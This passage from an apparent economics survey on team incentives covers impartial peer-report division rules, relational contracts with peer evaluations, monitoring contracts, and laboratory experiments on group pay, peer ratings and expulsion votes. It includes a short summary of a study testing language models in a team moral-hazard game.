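where *a* is how many times as much the third member deserves as the first, in the second member's opinion, and *b* is how many times as much the second deserves as the first, in the third member's opinion. The other two shares follow the same pattern.

The proof is that, whatever the second and third members report, the first could make a report that brings all three into agreement, and the rule would then have to choose the division they agreed on. Since the first member's share cannot depend on their own report, they must receive their share of that division whatever they actually report.

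This rule pays out the whole pot only when the three reports are consistent with one another. For example, the first member might say that the second deserves twice as much as the third, the second that the third deserves twice as much as the first, and the third that the first deserves twice as much as the second. Each then gets 28.6 percent of the pot, and 14 percent goes unpaid. A team of three that wants impartial reports therefore has to give up the balanced budget and needs somewhere to send the unpaid money.

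De Clippel and colleagues' method lets four or more members divide the whole sum using peer reports, without anyone's report affecting their own share. It splits the pot into as many equal parts as there are members and assigns each member the leftovers of one part. Each other member's slice of that part depends on reports, but not on that member's own report or the report of the person who gets the leftovers. The method needs at least four people because comparing two members' claims to a part requires the opinion of a third member who does not get its leftovers.

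If the reports nearly agree, the division is close to the one they imply. But reports that agree can still be inaccurate, and members can still trade favourable ratings. Suppose three members contribute equally. The first two each report that the other deserves twice as much as the third, while the third honestly reports that the first two deserve the same. The first two then get 40 percent each and the third gets 20. Because the reports are consistent, all the money is paid out and nothing looks wrong. If the first two each report that the other deserves ten times as much as the third, they get almost 48 percent each.

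A larger team makes such a deal less profitable but doesn't prevent it. Suppose two of four equals rate each other at twice the value of each of the other two, and the rule combines opinions by their geometric mean (for two opinions, the square root of their product). Each of the pair gets 29.3 percent instead of 25, and the other two get 20.7 percent each. With a pot of 10 million, each partner gains 0.43 million from the deal.

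When reports are impartial, a member's report cannot affect their own pay, so they lose nothing by being honest, but they also lose nothing by doing a friend a favour or settling a score. Keeping reports secret makes a deal to trade good reports harder to enforce, because neither partner can check that the other kept it. Secrecy offers less protection when members trust each other, as people who have worked together for years often do.

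### Reports that count only after the worst result

A firm that uses peer reports to set pay may also lie about them. If a bad report lets it keep part of a worker's pay, it has a reason to claim that a colleague complained. Deb, Li and Mukherjee, in *Relational Contracts with Subjective Peer Evaluations*, worked out how such a firm should use reports.

In this model, a firm employs two people over many periods. Everyone sees the joint output, but no court can verify it, so the firm pays the team bonus only because it would lose the workers' future cooperation if it broke its word. Each worker also gets a private, imperfect impression of the other's effort and reports it to the firm. To keep the firm honest, it must lose something whenever it cuts a worker's pay because of a bad report, such as part of the future value of the relationship. Because the impressions are imperfect, using the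 reports destroys value even when everyone works.

A patient firm does not need peer reports, because it cares enough about the future to keep its promise of a large bonus. An impatient firm can promise a smaller bonus, which it is less tempted to withhold, and use the reports to provide the rest of the incentive. This works only if little value is lost by doing so. Otherwise the relationship is worth so little that the firm would rather break its promise.

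Deb and colleagues found that a colleague's report should lower a worker's pay only if the report is the worst possible and output is at its lowest level. For example, suppose shirking saves a worker 200, and the lowest output occurs 10 percent of the time when both work and 50 percent when one shirks. A worker gets the worst report 10 percent of the time when working and 50 percent when shirking.

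If the firm punishes a worker on the worst report alone, the penalty must be 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500, and a hard worker loses 50 on average. If it punishes only when both bad signs appear, a hard worker faces a 1 percent chance of the penalty and a shirker a 25 percent chance. The penalty must rise to 833, but a hard worker loses only 8.33 on average.

In Deb and colleagues' main model, a worker's report never affects the worker's own pay. This excludes schemes that punish only when both workers also get bad reports, because a shirker could then escape punishment by praising the colleague. Deb and colleagues show that such a scheme can deter shirking alone and lying alone and still fail to deter someone who does both.

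They found an exception when shirking changes how closely the two impressions agree. If the impressions always match when both workers work but not when one shirks, the firm can reward matching reports. But two workers can make their reports match by agreeing to praise each other.

The model fits the finding in management research that firms use peer evaluation mainly for training and seldom for pay. However, management researchers usually attribute this to biased raters, and some firms use the ratings more heavily than would be optimal in the model. Deb and colleagues mention a mutual fund company that based 40 percent of a portfolio manager's bonus on teamwork, judged from structured feedback by team members.

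### Paying some members for their own work

An employer may have its own imperfect measures of individual effort, such as hours or written reports. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2023), in *Monitoring Team Members*, asked how to combine these measures with the team's result when members may not trust one another to work.

Suppose the employer has a signal about each member of the two-member team that is right 80 percent of the time. If the members trust each other to work, the cheapest bonus goes to a member only if their own signal is good and the project succeeds. The bonus must be 273 per member, and the employer pays 436 in total on average. But if a member expects the other to shirk, 273 is too little, and both may shirk.

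The employer can prevent this by giving one member enough to work in any case. It has three ways of arranging the pay:

| First member's bonus depends on | Second member's bonus depends on | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Own signal and success | Own signal and success | 873 |
| Own signal only | Own signal and success | 485 |
| Own signal only | Own signal only | 533 |

In the cheapest arrangement, the first member gets 333 for a good signal whether or not the project succeeds, and so works whatever the colleague does. The second member can count on this and works for the 273.

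The employer thus ignores the project's result when paying the first member, although the result contains information about that member's effort. This departs from Holmstrom's well-known principle that pay should depend on every signal that is informative about effort. Camboni and Porcellacchia suggest that this could explain why, among American firms with variable pay in 2019, about 90 percent paid individual bonuses and only 28 percent paid team bonuses. Firms may also prefer individual bonuses because they reduce free-riding, so distrust is not the only possible explanation for these figures.

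In larger teams, the employer should pay the members whose effort is easiest to measure only for their own signals. When efforts are strongly complementary, those among the remaining members whose effort is easier to measure should also get more protection against colleagues who shirk, and so higher pay. Members then compete to make their work visible, because each gains by becoming slightly easier to monitor than a colleague. But monitoring also reduces what the employer has to pay. In this "transparency trap", as Camboni and Porcellacchia call it, the competition continues until members earn no more than they would if the employer had never worried about trust.

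Members also gain when their colleagues are hard to monitor. In a 2022 draft, Camboni and Porcellacchia doubted that a firm could safely leave monitoring to its senior team members, because they have the most to lose if others become easier to monitor.

### A reward for proof that nobody collects

Park and Song (2025) showed in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams* that the mere option of checking on a colleague can secure effort at the lowest possible cost. Their contract promises each member a wage, plus a large bonus for proving that a colleague shirked. Both depend on the project's success.

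Suppose that in the two-member team, checking on the colleague costs 10 and yields proof half the time if the colleague is shirking. The wage is 303, just above what members need when they trust each other, and the reward for proof is 5,000.

1. A member who expects the colleague to shirk can work and check. The project succeeds one time in three, and the member can then expect the 303 plus half of the 5,000. After the costs of working and checking, this is worth 724 on average, compared with 34 from shirking without checking.
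2. Checking and then shirking is worse, because it makes the member less likely to collect the reward.
3. A member who expects the colleague to work has nothing to find and works for the 303 alone.
4. Both therefore work. Since both can foresee this, neither checks, and the employer never pays the reward.

The total is 606, compared with 1,200 under Winter's unequal public bonuses. Members also have less to work out, because shirking is a bad choice for each of them whatever the other does. Once each realises the same is true of the other, they see no point in checking.

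The reward for proving that a colleague shirked must depend on the team's success. If the employer paid for proof alone, a member who expected the colleague to shirk would check but not work, and both could end up shirking and checking on each other. The employer could not pay less by threatening to withhold a proven shirker's wage, because nobody checks when everyone is working.

The proof has to be hard evidence, since 5,000 is a strong temptation to invent an accusation or stage one. If one member shirks by agreement while the other works, checks and reports, the pair can expect 825 between them, four times the 206 they get from both working honestly. Park and Song's model leaves out such side deals. No court would enforce one, but two people who expect to work together for years could enforce it themselves with the same threats that members of Che and Yoo's teams use to keep each other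 working.

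## Laboratory experiments on group pay

Theory predicts that six people who share their revenue equally will each supply a sixth of the efficient effort. Nalbantian and Schotter tested this prediction and several other pay schemes on 408 students at New York University, most of them in anonymous groups of six. In every round, each student chose a number from 0 to 100 and paid the cost listed for it in a table. The instructions never described the number as effort. A computer added up the group's six numbers, applied a random shock and showed the students their group's output but not one another's choices.

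Each group stayed together for 25 rounds under one scheme and 25 under another. Students knew there would be a second part but not what it would involve. A session lasted about 80 minutes, and students earned an average of $14 or $15.

### Equal sharing

In the 33 groups that began with equal sharing, average effort fell from 34.9 in the first round to 18.6 in the last. That is about a quarter of the efficient level of 75, but about 50% above the predicted 12.5. Later experiments have found the same decline. In *Team Incentives and Leadership* (Drouvelis, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015), when four workers shared their output equally, effort started at about half of the maximum and declined over ten rounds.

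The gap between 18.6 and 12.5 is poor evidence that students were still cooperating at the end. Choosing 18.6 instead of 12.5 lowered a student's own payoff by only 0.38 points, or about a quarter of a cent. Careless choices also push the average up, because there is far more room for error above 12.5 than below it. The first-round figure of 34.9 is better evidence of cooperation, since choosing it cost a student 5 points, or about 3.5 cents.

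### Why targets failed

Holmstrom's group penalty did much worse than it could in theory. The target contract, described earlier, set a target of 450 units and paid a wage of 1.125 points if the group missed it. Everyone choosing 75 was an equilibrium, but average output in the last five rounds stayed below 300 units, even in groups that started with this contract. Typically, a group missed the target several times and then its output collapsed.

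The payoffs help explain why. Because of the random shock, a student who chose 75 along with the five others earned only 3.5 points on average, while choosing zero earned 1.125 for certain. The equilibrium thus offered less than 2.5 extra points in return for a cost of 56.25. If one of the others chose 50 instead of 75, the chance of reaching the target fell to about one in five, and a student who still chose 75 lost more than 30 points on average.

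Luck is only part of the explanation. In further sessions, Nalbantian and Schotter lowered the target to 240 units or removed the random shock, and groups with a target still did substantially worse than groups that competed against each other. Without the shock, a group whose members all worked at 75 would have earned 56.25 points per member. The remaining explanation is that each student doubted the other five would work that hard.

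Groups that moved to the target contract after 25 rounds of equal sharing initially put in about 9 more units of effort than groups that moved to gainsharing. By the last five rounds, they were putting in almost 17 fewer units than gainsharing groups with similar histories.

Under gainsharing, each group's target was its average output in the last ten rounds of equal sharing. Gainsharing led to lower average output than competition between teams, and results varied more from group to group. The students had not known that their earlier output would set the target. Employees who do know may hold back to keep a future target low, so this test probably overstates how well gainsharing works.

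A scheme that Nalbantian and Schotter call profit sharing paid group members nothing below 75 units and an equal share of all revenue at or above that level. Its equilibrium effort is only 19.1, and output was low but fairly uniform across groups.

A threshold can work when missing it costs members little and passing it rewards individual effort. In *Limiting the Leader* (Boosey, Isaac and Ramalingam, 2022), teams of four shared their revenue equally until it could cover a monitoring cost of 20. Beyond that point, members automatically received the remaining revenue in proportion to their investments. Investment rose quickly towards the maximum, although everyone investing nothing was also an equilibrium. But the scheme does not suit team production, because it needs a measure of each person's contribution.

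### What a group carries over

A group's experience under one pay scheme affected its effort under the next. Students chose higher effort under target contracts, profit sharing and team competition when they started with the scheme than when they switched to it from equal sharing. Groups whose average effort was below 10 at the end of equal sharing began the next scheme with 19 units less effort than groups that had ended between 30 and 40.

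In 37 groups that switched to equal sharing from another scheme, Nalbantian and Schotter found no significant link between initial effort and either the earlier scheme or how hard the group had worked under it. A sample that small could miss a moderate effect. Their explanation is that students who have watched a group shirk won't risk relying on it, even where everyone working is an equilibrium. Under equal sharing, though, a student's best choice doesn't depend on trusting the group.

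Since the groups stayed together, low effort after equal sharing could reflect students' mistrust of their particular teammates or something they had learned about the game. *A new solution for the moral hazard problem in team production* (Guillen, Merrett and Slonim, 2013) supports the mistrust explanation. University of Sydney students shared output equally in teams of four for ten rounds, and contributions declined. When students in the comparison group then started again with new partners under the same rules, contributions returned to their first-round level.

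### Unequal bonuses

Winter's unequal bonuses are meant to overcome this kind of mistrust. Goerg, Kube and Zultan, in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested the idea by varying the rewards and the way members' efforts combined. Unequal rewards could raise effort by helping a team coordinate, but the effect depended strongly on how efforts combined, as it does in Winter's model. The researchers concluded that equal pay for equal workers is neither necessary nor sufficient for high performance. Resentment of unequal pay therefore does not always cancel out the gain in coordination.

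### Competing teams

In Nalbantian and Schotter's team competition, each of two six-person groups shared its own revenue, and the group with the lower output paid the other 360 points, or 60 per member. The researchers calculated that everyone choosing an effort of 75 was an equilibrium. Competing groups ended with higher average output than groups under any of the sharing or target schemes, and their results varied less than under the target contract or gainsharing. Their average output still stayed below 300 units, while the efficient level was 450.

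A fixed prize has one of the weaknesses of a target, because a team that expects to lose has little reason to try. Guillen and colleagues instead make the payment proportional to the gap between the teams. For example, two teams could each be like the one in the six-member example, where equal sharing gives each member 0.25 for an extra unit of effort. Each member of the team with lower output would also pay 1.25 for every unit of the gap, and each member of the other team would receive 1.25 per unit.

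An extra unit of effort widens a team's lead or narrows its deficit by one unit, so the member who supplies it earns 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.50, the unit's full selling price. Each member does best to choose an effort of 75, whatever anyone else does.

Six people pay exactly what the other six receive, so the budget balances across the two teams. Holmstrom's theorem does not rule this out, because pay depends on two measured outputs instead of one. In effect, each team is the other's outside claimant. Luck shifts money between the teams but does not change what an extra unit of effort earns. If one member falls ill, the others have as much reason to work as before, whereas under a fixed target they might give up.

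However, the payments can be very large. If one team works at 75 and the other at 12.5, each member of the second team owes 468.75, more than eight times what it would have cost them to work.

In each round of the experiment, students in teams of four decided how much of 100 cents to contribute to a team project. In most versions, every cent contributed paid half a cent to each of the four members. The first ten rounds had no payments between teams. The students then got new partners and played ten more rounds, in most cases with such payments. The table shows average contributions in the last ten rounds for different sizes of payment.

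| What a member gets back per cent contributed | Is contributing everything dominant? | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, no payments between teams | No | 51% |
| 0.50 | No | 57% |
| 0.75 | No | 68% |
| 0.90 | No | 84% |
| 1.10 | Yes | 89% |
| 1.25 | Yes | 81% |
| 1.75 | Yes | 96% |

In the main version, with a return of 1.25, contributions rose from 35 percent in the first ten rounds to 81 percent in the last ten. In teams without the scheme, contributions fell from 55 to 51 percent between the same periods and were only about 10 percent in the final round.

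Contributions did not jump when the return passed 1, above which contributing everything is a dominant strategy. At a return of 0.90, a student who cared only about money should have contributed nothing, yet the average contribution was 84 percent. Guillen and colleagues suggest that students also valued what their teammates earned, so a return slightly below 1 was enough to get many students to contribute. An employer may therefore get most of the benefit with smaller payments than the theory requires.

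Competition itself also raised contributions. With the return held at 0.50, contributions rose by 19 percentage points when the payments between teams began, but showing students another team's total did not raise them. In the last round, teams that were behind contributed 71 percent when they had to pay the winners, compared with 23 percent when the experimenters funded the reward.

The teams could defeat the scheme by agreeing to do less. In the experiment, this would have lowered everyone's earnings, because each student earned 100 cents a round if all contributed nothing and 200 cents if all contributed everything. Such an agreement becomes a danger when the employer keeps most of the output. Guillen and colleagues note that payments between teams could create the right incentives even if members received no share of output.

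Suppose the two teams of six get only a fixed wage, plus or minus 1.5 for each unit of the gap. If all twelve members work at 75, the gap is zero, so each receives only the wage and bears an effort cost of 56.25. If all twelve idle, the gap is still zero, and each is 56.25 better off. Any member could break an agreement to idle by working at 75, which would bring in 112.5. But teams that compete every month could punish this by returning to full effort, much as the pairs in Che and Yoo's model punish shirking.

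In *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments*, Sutter and Strassmair (2007) tested how communication affects effort when teams compete. Teams of three competed for a fixed prize that the losers paid to the winners. Online chat within a team raised effort, and chat between rival teams lowered it.

In one version, each student could exchange messages with only one member of the rival team. One member of such a pair receives the prize that the other pays, so the prize doesn't change their combined payoff. That payoff is highest when each chooses an effort of 25, whereas the equilibrium effort without an agreement is 62.5. The rules banned threats and side payments, both of which could make collusion easier in a firm.

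Sabotage is a smaller danger in Guillen and colleagues' scheme. In their main version, sabotage is profitable only if it destroys at least 1.67 times as much as the same effort would have produced.

*Adding Tournament to Tournament* reports that prizes for the better team raised effort, but that free-riding remained substantial and effort declined over time. Adding prizes within each team kept effort up. But competition within a team can discourage members from helping one another. Dutcher (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*, found that competitive bonuses generally did worse than non-competitive pay for this reason.

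### Supervision

Nalbantian and Schotter also compared group pay with direct supervision of individuals. Thirty students each earned 112.5 points unless a random check showed that they had chosen an effort below 75, in which case they earned 18.75. Working was worthwhile only if the chance of a check was above 60 percent. When the chance was 70 percent, median effort was 75. When it was 30 percent, effort fell to almost zero among students who had already experienced the 70 percent chance. Students who started with the 30 percent chance sometimes worked harder than was in their own interest.

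The comparison leaves out the cost of supervision. Six people each paid a wage of 112.5 receive 675 in total, which is all the revenue they produce by working at 75, so no money remains for inspections.

Drouvelis and colleagues gave the whole output to a leader who could see what each worker had done and reward them individually. Effort rose, and team earnings reached almost 90 percent of the maximum. Leaders paid workers enough to cover the cost of their effort but kept most of the surplus. When teams could vote on how much of the output their leader would control, they tended to give the leader less than half.

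### From chosen numbers to real work

In most of these experiments, participants chose a number to represent their effort, and each number had a set monetary cost. The experimenters therefore knew exactly which choice was efficient and could change the pay formula while keeping everything else the same. This design is good for testing whether people respond to a scheme's incentives and whether a group can reach the better of two equilibria.

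Laboratory experiments are a poor way to predict how much a scheme would raise output at work, where effort also depends on tiredness, boredom, pride and what colleagues can see. Nalbantian and Schotter acknowledged that real workers talk to one another, set norms and enforce them. Anonymous students in an 80-minute session had little chance to do any of this, and could not make threats that depend on working together for years. Target contracts might work better in an established crew than they did among these students.

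In *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave 248 students at Zhejiang University in China a real task: dragging sliders on a screen to the exact midpoint of a scale. They first measured each student's ability in a round that paid for each slider. They then paired the students at random and assigned each pair to one of three pay schemes: equal sharing, winner-takes-all, or piece rates, which paid students for their own sliders.

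Partners knew each other's earlier scores and could watch each other's progress. In 75 of the 124 pairs, neither partner earned anything from the round unless the pair reached a threshold. For 51 of those pairs, the threshold was their combined score from the first round, and for the other 24 it was 10 percent higher.

| Scheme | Sliders per pair, no threshold | Sliders per pair, with threshold | Pairs that reached the threshold |
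|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 88.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| Piece rates | 86.6 | 81.6 | 64% |
| Winner-takes-all | 76.6 | 78.1 | 56% |

Students produced about as much under equal sharing as under piece rates, even though equal sharing halves what a student earns from each extra slider and so should reduce the output of a student who cares only about money. Across the whole sample, output was also significantly higher under equal sharing than under winner-takes-all.

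Equal sharing did better because the weaker partners produced more under it than under either of the other schemes, while the stronger partners produced about the same under all three. Freeman and colleagues attribute this to guilt, because a weaker partner who slacks off under equal sharing takes money from someone who is producing more. In 24 of the online chats that followed, weaker partners wrote that they would feel guilty about letting the other person down.

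Other studies have found that slider output responds only weakly to pay, which could explain why equal sharing matched piece rates overall, but not why only the weaker partners did better. Guilt may also be less effective in a team of twenty, where no colleague bears much of the loss and few can see who caused it.

The threshold had no significant effect on output, but it changed how partners dealt with each other. When they could discuss which scheme to use next, 24 of the 75 pairs with a threshold talked about the need to cooperate, compared with 2 of the 49 pairs without one. The stronger partner taught the weaker one how to do the task better in 11 pairs, 10 of which had a threshold.

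Pairs with a threshold also chose equal sharing for the next round more often (35 percent, compared with 16 percent of pairs without one). Most pairs still preferred piece rates, including nearly two thirds of those that had just worked under equal sharing.

### Language models in Holmstrom's team problem

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gave AI language models a version of the same problem. A model could either keep a small reward or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a danger in its partner's task. In the main test, partners were scripted so that the team succeeded if the model paid and failed if it did not. Paying was therefore in the model's interest only if its share of the team's reward exceeded 0.35 plus the fee. Malenfant varied the share and the fee over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to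 the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 paid more than half the time throughout, although both answered questions about the payoffs correctly. The script removed the doubt about partners' behaviour that had undermined the students' target contracts, so the results may not carry over to a team whose members all choose for themselves. In games without scripted partners, for example, Fable 5 paid only 6 percent of the time at a fee of 0.15 and never at 0.40.

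## Experiments on peer evaluation and expulsion

In most group-pay experiments, students could not reward or punish individual teammates. Other experiments have let members vote on how to divide their earnings, rate one another's work or expel a teammate. The results depend heavily on how much of one another's work members can see and whether they can gain from a false report.

### Votes on who contributed most

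In *Peer Evaluation and Team Performance* (Morgan, Neckermann and Sisak, 2021), 231 students in Rotterdam made rough estimates of quantities such as how many litres of toothpaste people in the United Kingdom use each year. The members of each three-person group worked alone for five minutes and then together for up to ten.

Some groups received a fixed €15. Others could earn up to €35, depending on how close their answer was, and a random draw decided which of the three members got 50, 30 and 20 percent. Groups under peer evaluation could earn the same amount, but votes decided the shares. Each member voted privately for whichever of the other two had contributed more. A member with two votes got 50 percent, a member with one vote got 30 percent and a member with none got 20 percent. If each member got one vote, a random draw decided the shares.

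| | Fixed pay | Group pay | Group pay with peer evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to impress the group (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Minutes worked together | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Speaking turns | 9.7 | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| Individual answer sheets with no final answer | 8% | 17% | 24% |
| Value of the group's answer under group pay | €12.13 | €12.95 | €13.20 |

Students who faced a vote were more eager to impress, worked longer and talked more, but peer evaluation added only €0.25 to the value of an answer. The margin of error was about €3 either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain or loss. Group pay also did no better than fixed pay, which suggests that trying harder did little for accuracy on these problems.

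The votes did not reward accuracy either. The student with the best individual answer won both votes only 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent if winners had been picked at random. Voters had almost no reason to lie, because their own vote could change their expected share by only about three percentage points. But they did not know the right answer when they voted, so they judged one another by what they could see and tended to vote for students who spoke more, wrote down more steps or took an unusual approach.

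The published version of *Peer Evaluation and Team Performance* added an online experiment, in which peer evaluation also increased motivation, working time and communication but did not significantly change performance. The paper suggests that members may put their extra effort into impressing one another, and that working harder against a time limit may leave more solutions unfinished. The increase in answer sheets with no final answer fits the second explanation.

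In the Rotterdam experiment, groups with a majority of women earned €5 to €7 less under peer evaluation than under group pay alone, although voters did not favour men. Morgan and colleagues suggest that some women performed worse under the pressure of being judged. They had not planned this comparison, and it uses 71 group answers across all three schemes, so it needs a separate test.

Peer evaluation lowered performance in Corgnet's (2012) *Peer Evaluations And Team Performance*, which had teams do a real task and used members' assessments of one another to divide the profit. Teams of acquaintances did worse than teams of strangers. Corgnet conjectures that friends start out wanting to work hard for one another, but that rating each other undermines this and may lead them to retaliate. Concern for equality also strongly influenced the ratings. If members prefer to keep shares equal, working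 harder earns them little extra.

### Leaving members out of their own proposals

Peer-set pay worked better when team members could see exactly what their colleagues had done and could not propose money for themselves. Grieder and Schuhmacher (2025), in *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations*, put 200 business students into teams of one manager and three employees for eight rounds. In each round, each employee had 40 points and chose how many to spend on effort. Each point spent added 1.5 points to a bonus pool for the three employees. The manager saw only the team's total output, while the employees also saw one another's effort.

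Each employee then proposed a division of the pool. In some teams, employees could give themselves a share, and in others they could divide the pool only between their two colleagues. The bonuses were either the average of the three proposals or set by the manager after reading them. The manager's own pay did not depend on the division. Grieder and Schuhmacher called a bonus fair if it matched the employee's share of the team's effort.

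| Who sets the bonuses | Can employees propose pay for themselves? | Average effort, out of 40 | Average error in a proposed bonus | Average gap between actual and fair bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of proposals | Yes | 19.6 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Average of proposals | No | 27.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Manager | Yes | 19.7 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Manager | No | 19.7 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

Proposals were much more accurate when employees had to leave themselves out, whoever made the final decision. All four kinds of team started at about the same level of effort, but effort rose only when the average of those proposals set the bonuses. By the last round, 56 percent of the employees in those teams spent more than 30 points, compared with 14 to 18 percent in the others.

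Because these proposals are averaged, employees cannot change their own bonus by lying, as under the impartial rules described earlier. Honest proposals also make effort worthwhile. If the three split the pool equally, an employee would get back only half a point for each point spent. With honest proposals and everyone spending 40 points, an employee who cuts that by two points loses about 2.5 points of bonus.

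Managers wasted much of the accurate information they received. They tended to give low contributors more, and high contributors less, than the average of the proposals. Grieder and Schuhmacher had expected this because proposals that leave out the proposer are hard to combine. Suppose the fair bonuses are 30, 60 and 90. If all three employees are honest, the first proposes 72 and 108 for the other two, the second proposes 45 and 135, and the third proposes 60 and 120. A manager has to work back from the ratios in these proposals to find the fair bonuses. Adding up the proposals for each employee and dividing by three gives 35, 64 and 81, which is close to the fair bonuses.

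The averaging rule underpays people who do more than their colleagues. If one employee spends 40 points and the other two spend nothing, the pool is 60. That employee gets back only 40, because in their own proposal they have to give a third of the pool to the other two.

The size of the gain is uncertain because each arrangement had only 12 or 13 teams. Grieder and Schuhmacher also did not test an equal split of the pool, but they cite an earlier experiment by Dong, Falvey and Luckraz in which averaging such proposals produced more effort than splitting equally.

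### Marking down rivals

Members have more reason to lie when a bad rating for a colleague improves their own chances. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2007), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm paid 160 students, in groups of eight, to prepare letters and address the envelopes by hand for 30 minutes. The students and a supervisor then each counted the envelopes in every student's box and rated the quality of one envelope from each box. A postal worker did the same, giving the researchers an independent measure.

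Under piece rates, students earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In the contests, the student with the highest adjusted output also won $25. When only the supervisor's assessment counted, the prize raised output by about 1.1 envelopes per student. When pay and the prize depended on the average assessment of the supervisor and the seven rivals, output was about 2.5 envelopes lower than in the supervised contest, and lower than under piece rates. Quality fell slightly.

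Rivals credited each student with about two adjusted envelopes fewer than the postal worker did. Only 60 percent of students in this contest expected their rivals to report their output correctly, compared with 88 percent across the whole experiment. Carpenter and colleagues attributed the fall in output to these doubts, because students have less reason to work if they expect rivals to misreport their output.

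About half of the undercounting may not have been motivated by money. Students also undercounted their rivals' output by almost one envelope in the contest where only the supervisor's assessment mattered, although this difference was only marginally significant. Under piece rates, where nobody was competing, they gave one another slightly too much credit.

The students competed as individuals, so they had no joint output to protect. Members of a team that divides its profit by ratings face a milder version of the same temptation.

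### Inflated ratings in the classroom

Teachers who use peer ratings to grade group projects often have the opposite problem. Duzhin reports in *Learning in Teams* that in courses at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, almost all students give top marks to protect their friends' grades when they score teammates on a fixed scale, such as out of 10.

Asking students to divide a fixed number of points prevents them from giving everyone the maximum. But students who can give points to themselves gain by claiming all of them. Forbidding this can still produce unfair grades, even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose one of three students does half of the work. That student gets 44 percent of the points if the other two do a quarter each, but 50 percent if one teammate does the rest and the other does nothing.

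A strong student therefore gets full credit only when some teammates contribute nothing. Duzhin has often seen strong students do all the work themselves and thinks this rule encourages it. The same averaging rule raised effort in Grieder and Schuhmacher's experiment, but employees there chose their effort separately and nobody could stop a colleague from contributing. In a real project, a capable member can take over other people's tasks.

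Duzhin proposed a different rule for teams of five or more:

1. For each pair of students, the rule looks at how every other teammate divides the credit between the two and takes the median, or middle, opinion.
2. It combines these medians into an estimate of what each student contributed.
3. It bases 95 percent of a student's grade on that estimate and 5 percent on how closely the student's own report matches the estimates for the whole team.

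In a team of five, the other three members judge each pair. If two of them report that Ana did twice as much as Ben, and Ana's friend reports that she did ten times as much, the rule uses the middle report, which is twice as much. A single liar among honest teammates therefore changes nobody's estimated contribution and loses part of the 5 percent.

The penalty for lying is small. A report that is wrong by 20 percent on average loses the student about 1 percent of an average grade, which many people would give up to help a friend. The rule also rewards agreement, whether or not the reports are true. A team that agrees to rate everyone equally gets full marks for consistency, and 28 of Duzhin's 220 teams did so, though some may have believed that their members contributed equally. The rule protects against two friends who lie together only in teams of seven or more, and Duzhin's teams had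 five or six members. Students also had to explain their ratings in writing, and Duzhin gave less weight to poorly explained ratings.

Duzhin used versions of this rule with 1,201 students. Among pairs of raters who distinguished between their teammates, 54 percent ranked the team in nearly the same order. Duzhin infers that about 73 percent of the students were honest, because both raters would then be honest in about 54 percent of pairs. This estimate equates agreement with honesty and leaves out students who gave everyone the same score. Duzhin also did not compare the rule with any other, so the high agreement may not be due to the rule.

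Randazzo-Davis, Nelson and Nelson (2025), in *Beyond the Grade*, also see value in student ratings, because peers notice kinds of collaboration that teachers miss. They recommend that teachers set clear criteria and monitor the ratings for fairness.

### Voting to expel

A vote to expel someone has a larger effect than a low rating. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) tested such votes with 128 Brown University students in groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, each student had 10 experimental dollars and chose how much to put into a group account. Every dollar in the account paid 20 cents to each member, so it was worth $3.20 to a full group but only 20 cents to the student who contributed it. Students could see how much each member had contributed, but not who that member was.

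After every round except the last, members could vote against any of the others. If at least half of the group voted against someone, that person spent the remaining rounds in a second group with only $5 a round and no votes. Each member who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, or about one real cent.

Some students played 15 rounds without expulsion and then 15 with it. Others played both sets of rounds with expulsion. The table shows contributions as a share of what students had, excluding members already expelled.

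| | First round | Later rounds | Average number expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | 31% in round 3, 8% in round 15 | None |
| Expulsion, after 15 rounds without it | 83% | 98% in round 12 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion from the start | 87% | 90–94% up to round 14 | 2.25 |
| Expulsion for a second time | 95% | 100% in rounds 10–13 | 1.25 |

Every group that could expel members also had higher average earnings than every group that could not, even when expelled members were counted.

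Students could lose far more from expulsion than they could gain by free-riding. A student who contributed nothing instead of $10 gained $8 in that round. Each member of a full group earned $32 a round when everyone contributed everything, while expelled students soon stopped contributing and earned about $5. Expulsion could therefore cost a student up to about $27 in every remaining round.

Groups rarely had to expel anyone, because votes also served as warnings. Members could see how many votes they had received, and each vote against a student was associated with an increase of about 40 cents in that student's next contribution. When a group expelled someone else, students who had received no votes lowered their contributions slightly on average.

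Contributions fell sharply in the last round, which was not followed by a vote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that members had contributed mainly because they feared expulsion, and that relying on this threat had kept them from learning to trust one another. The final drop is much milder in experiments where students can talk or where high contributors play together. Cooperation recovered when students played with expulsion a second time. Contributions began at 95 percent, even though the students had seen them collapse at the end of the first game.

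*Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a follow-up in which students could expel others only after round 5 of 15. In one version, they also voted after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained. The prospect of this second vote raised contributions in the rounds before it.

In the Brown experiment, groups expelled only their lowest contributor, or the lowest and next-lowest together. But the experiment gave members no reason to expel anyone else. Expelled students had contributed just over $6 on average in the round that led to their expulsion, and at that rate each was still worth $1.20 a round to every other member. The group lost this income and got nothing in return. Voters who cared only about money would never have expelled anyone, so some must have been willing to pay to punish free-riders.

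The experiment therefore does not show how members would vote if they could divide an expelled colleague's share among themselves, as in the earlier example of five founders. Voters also saw exactly how much each person had contributed, information that a team rarely has.

### Removal in a student competition

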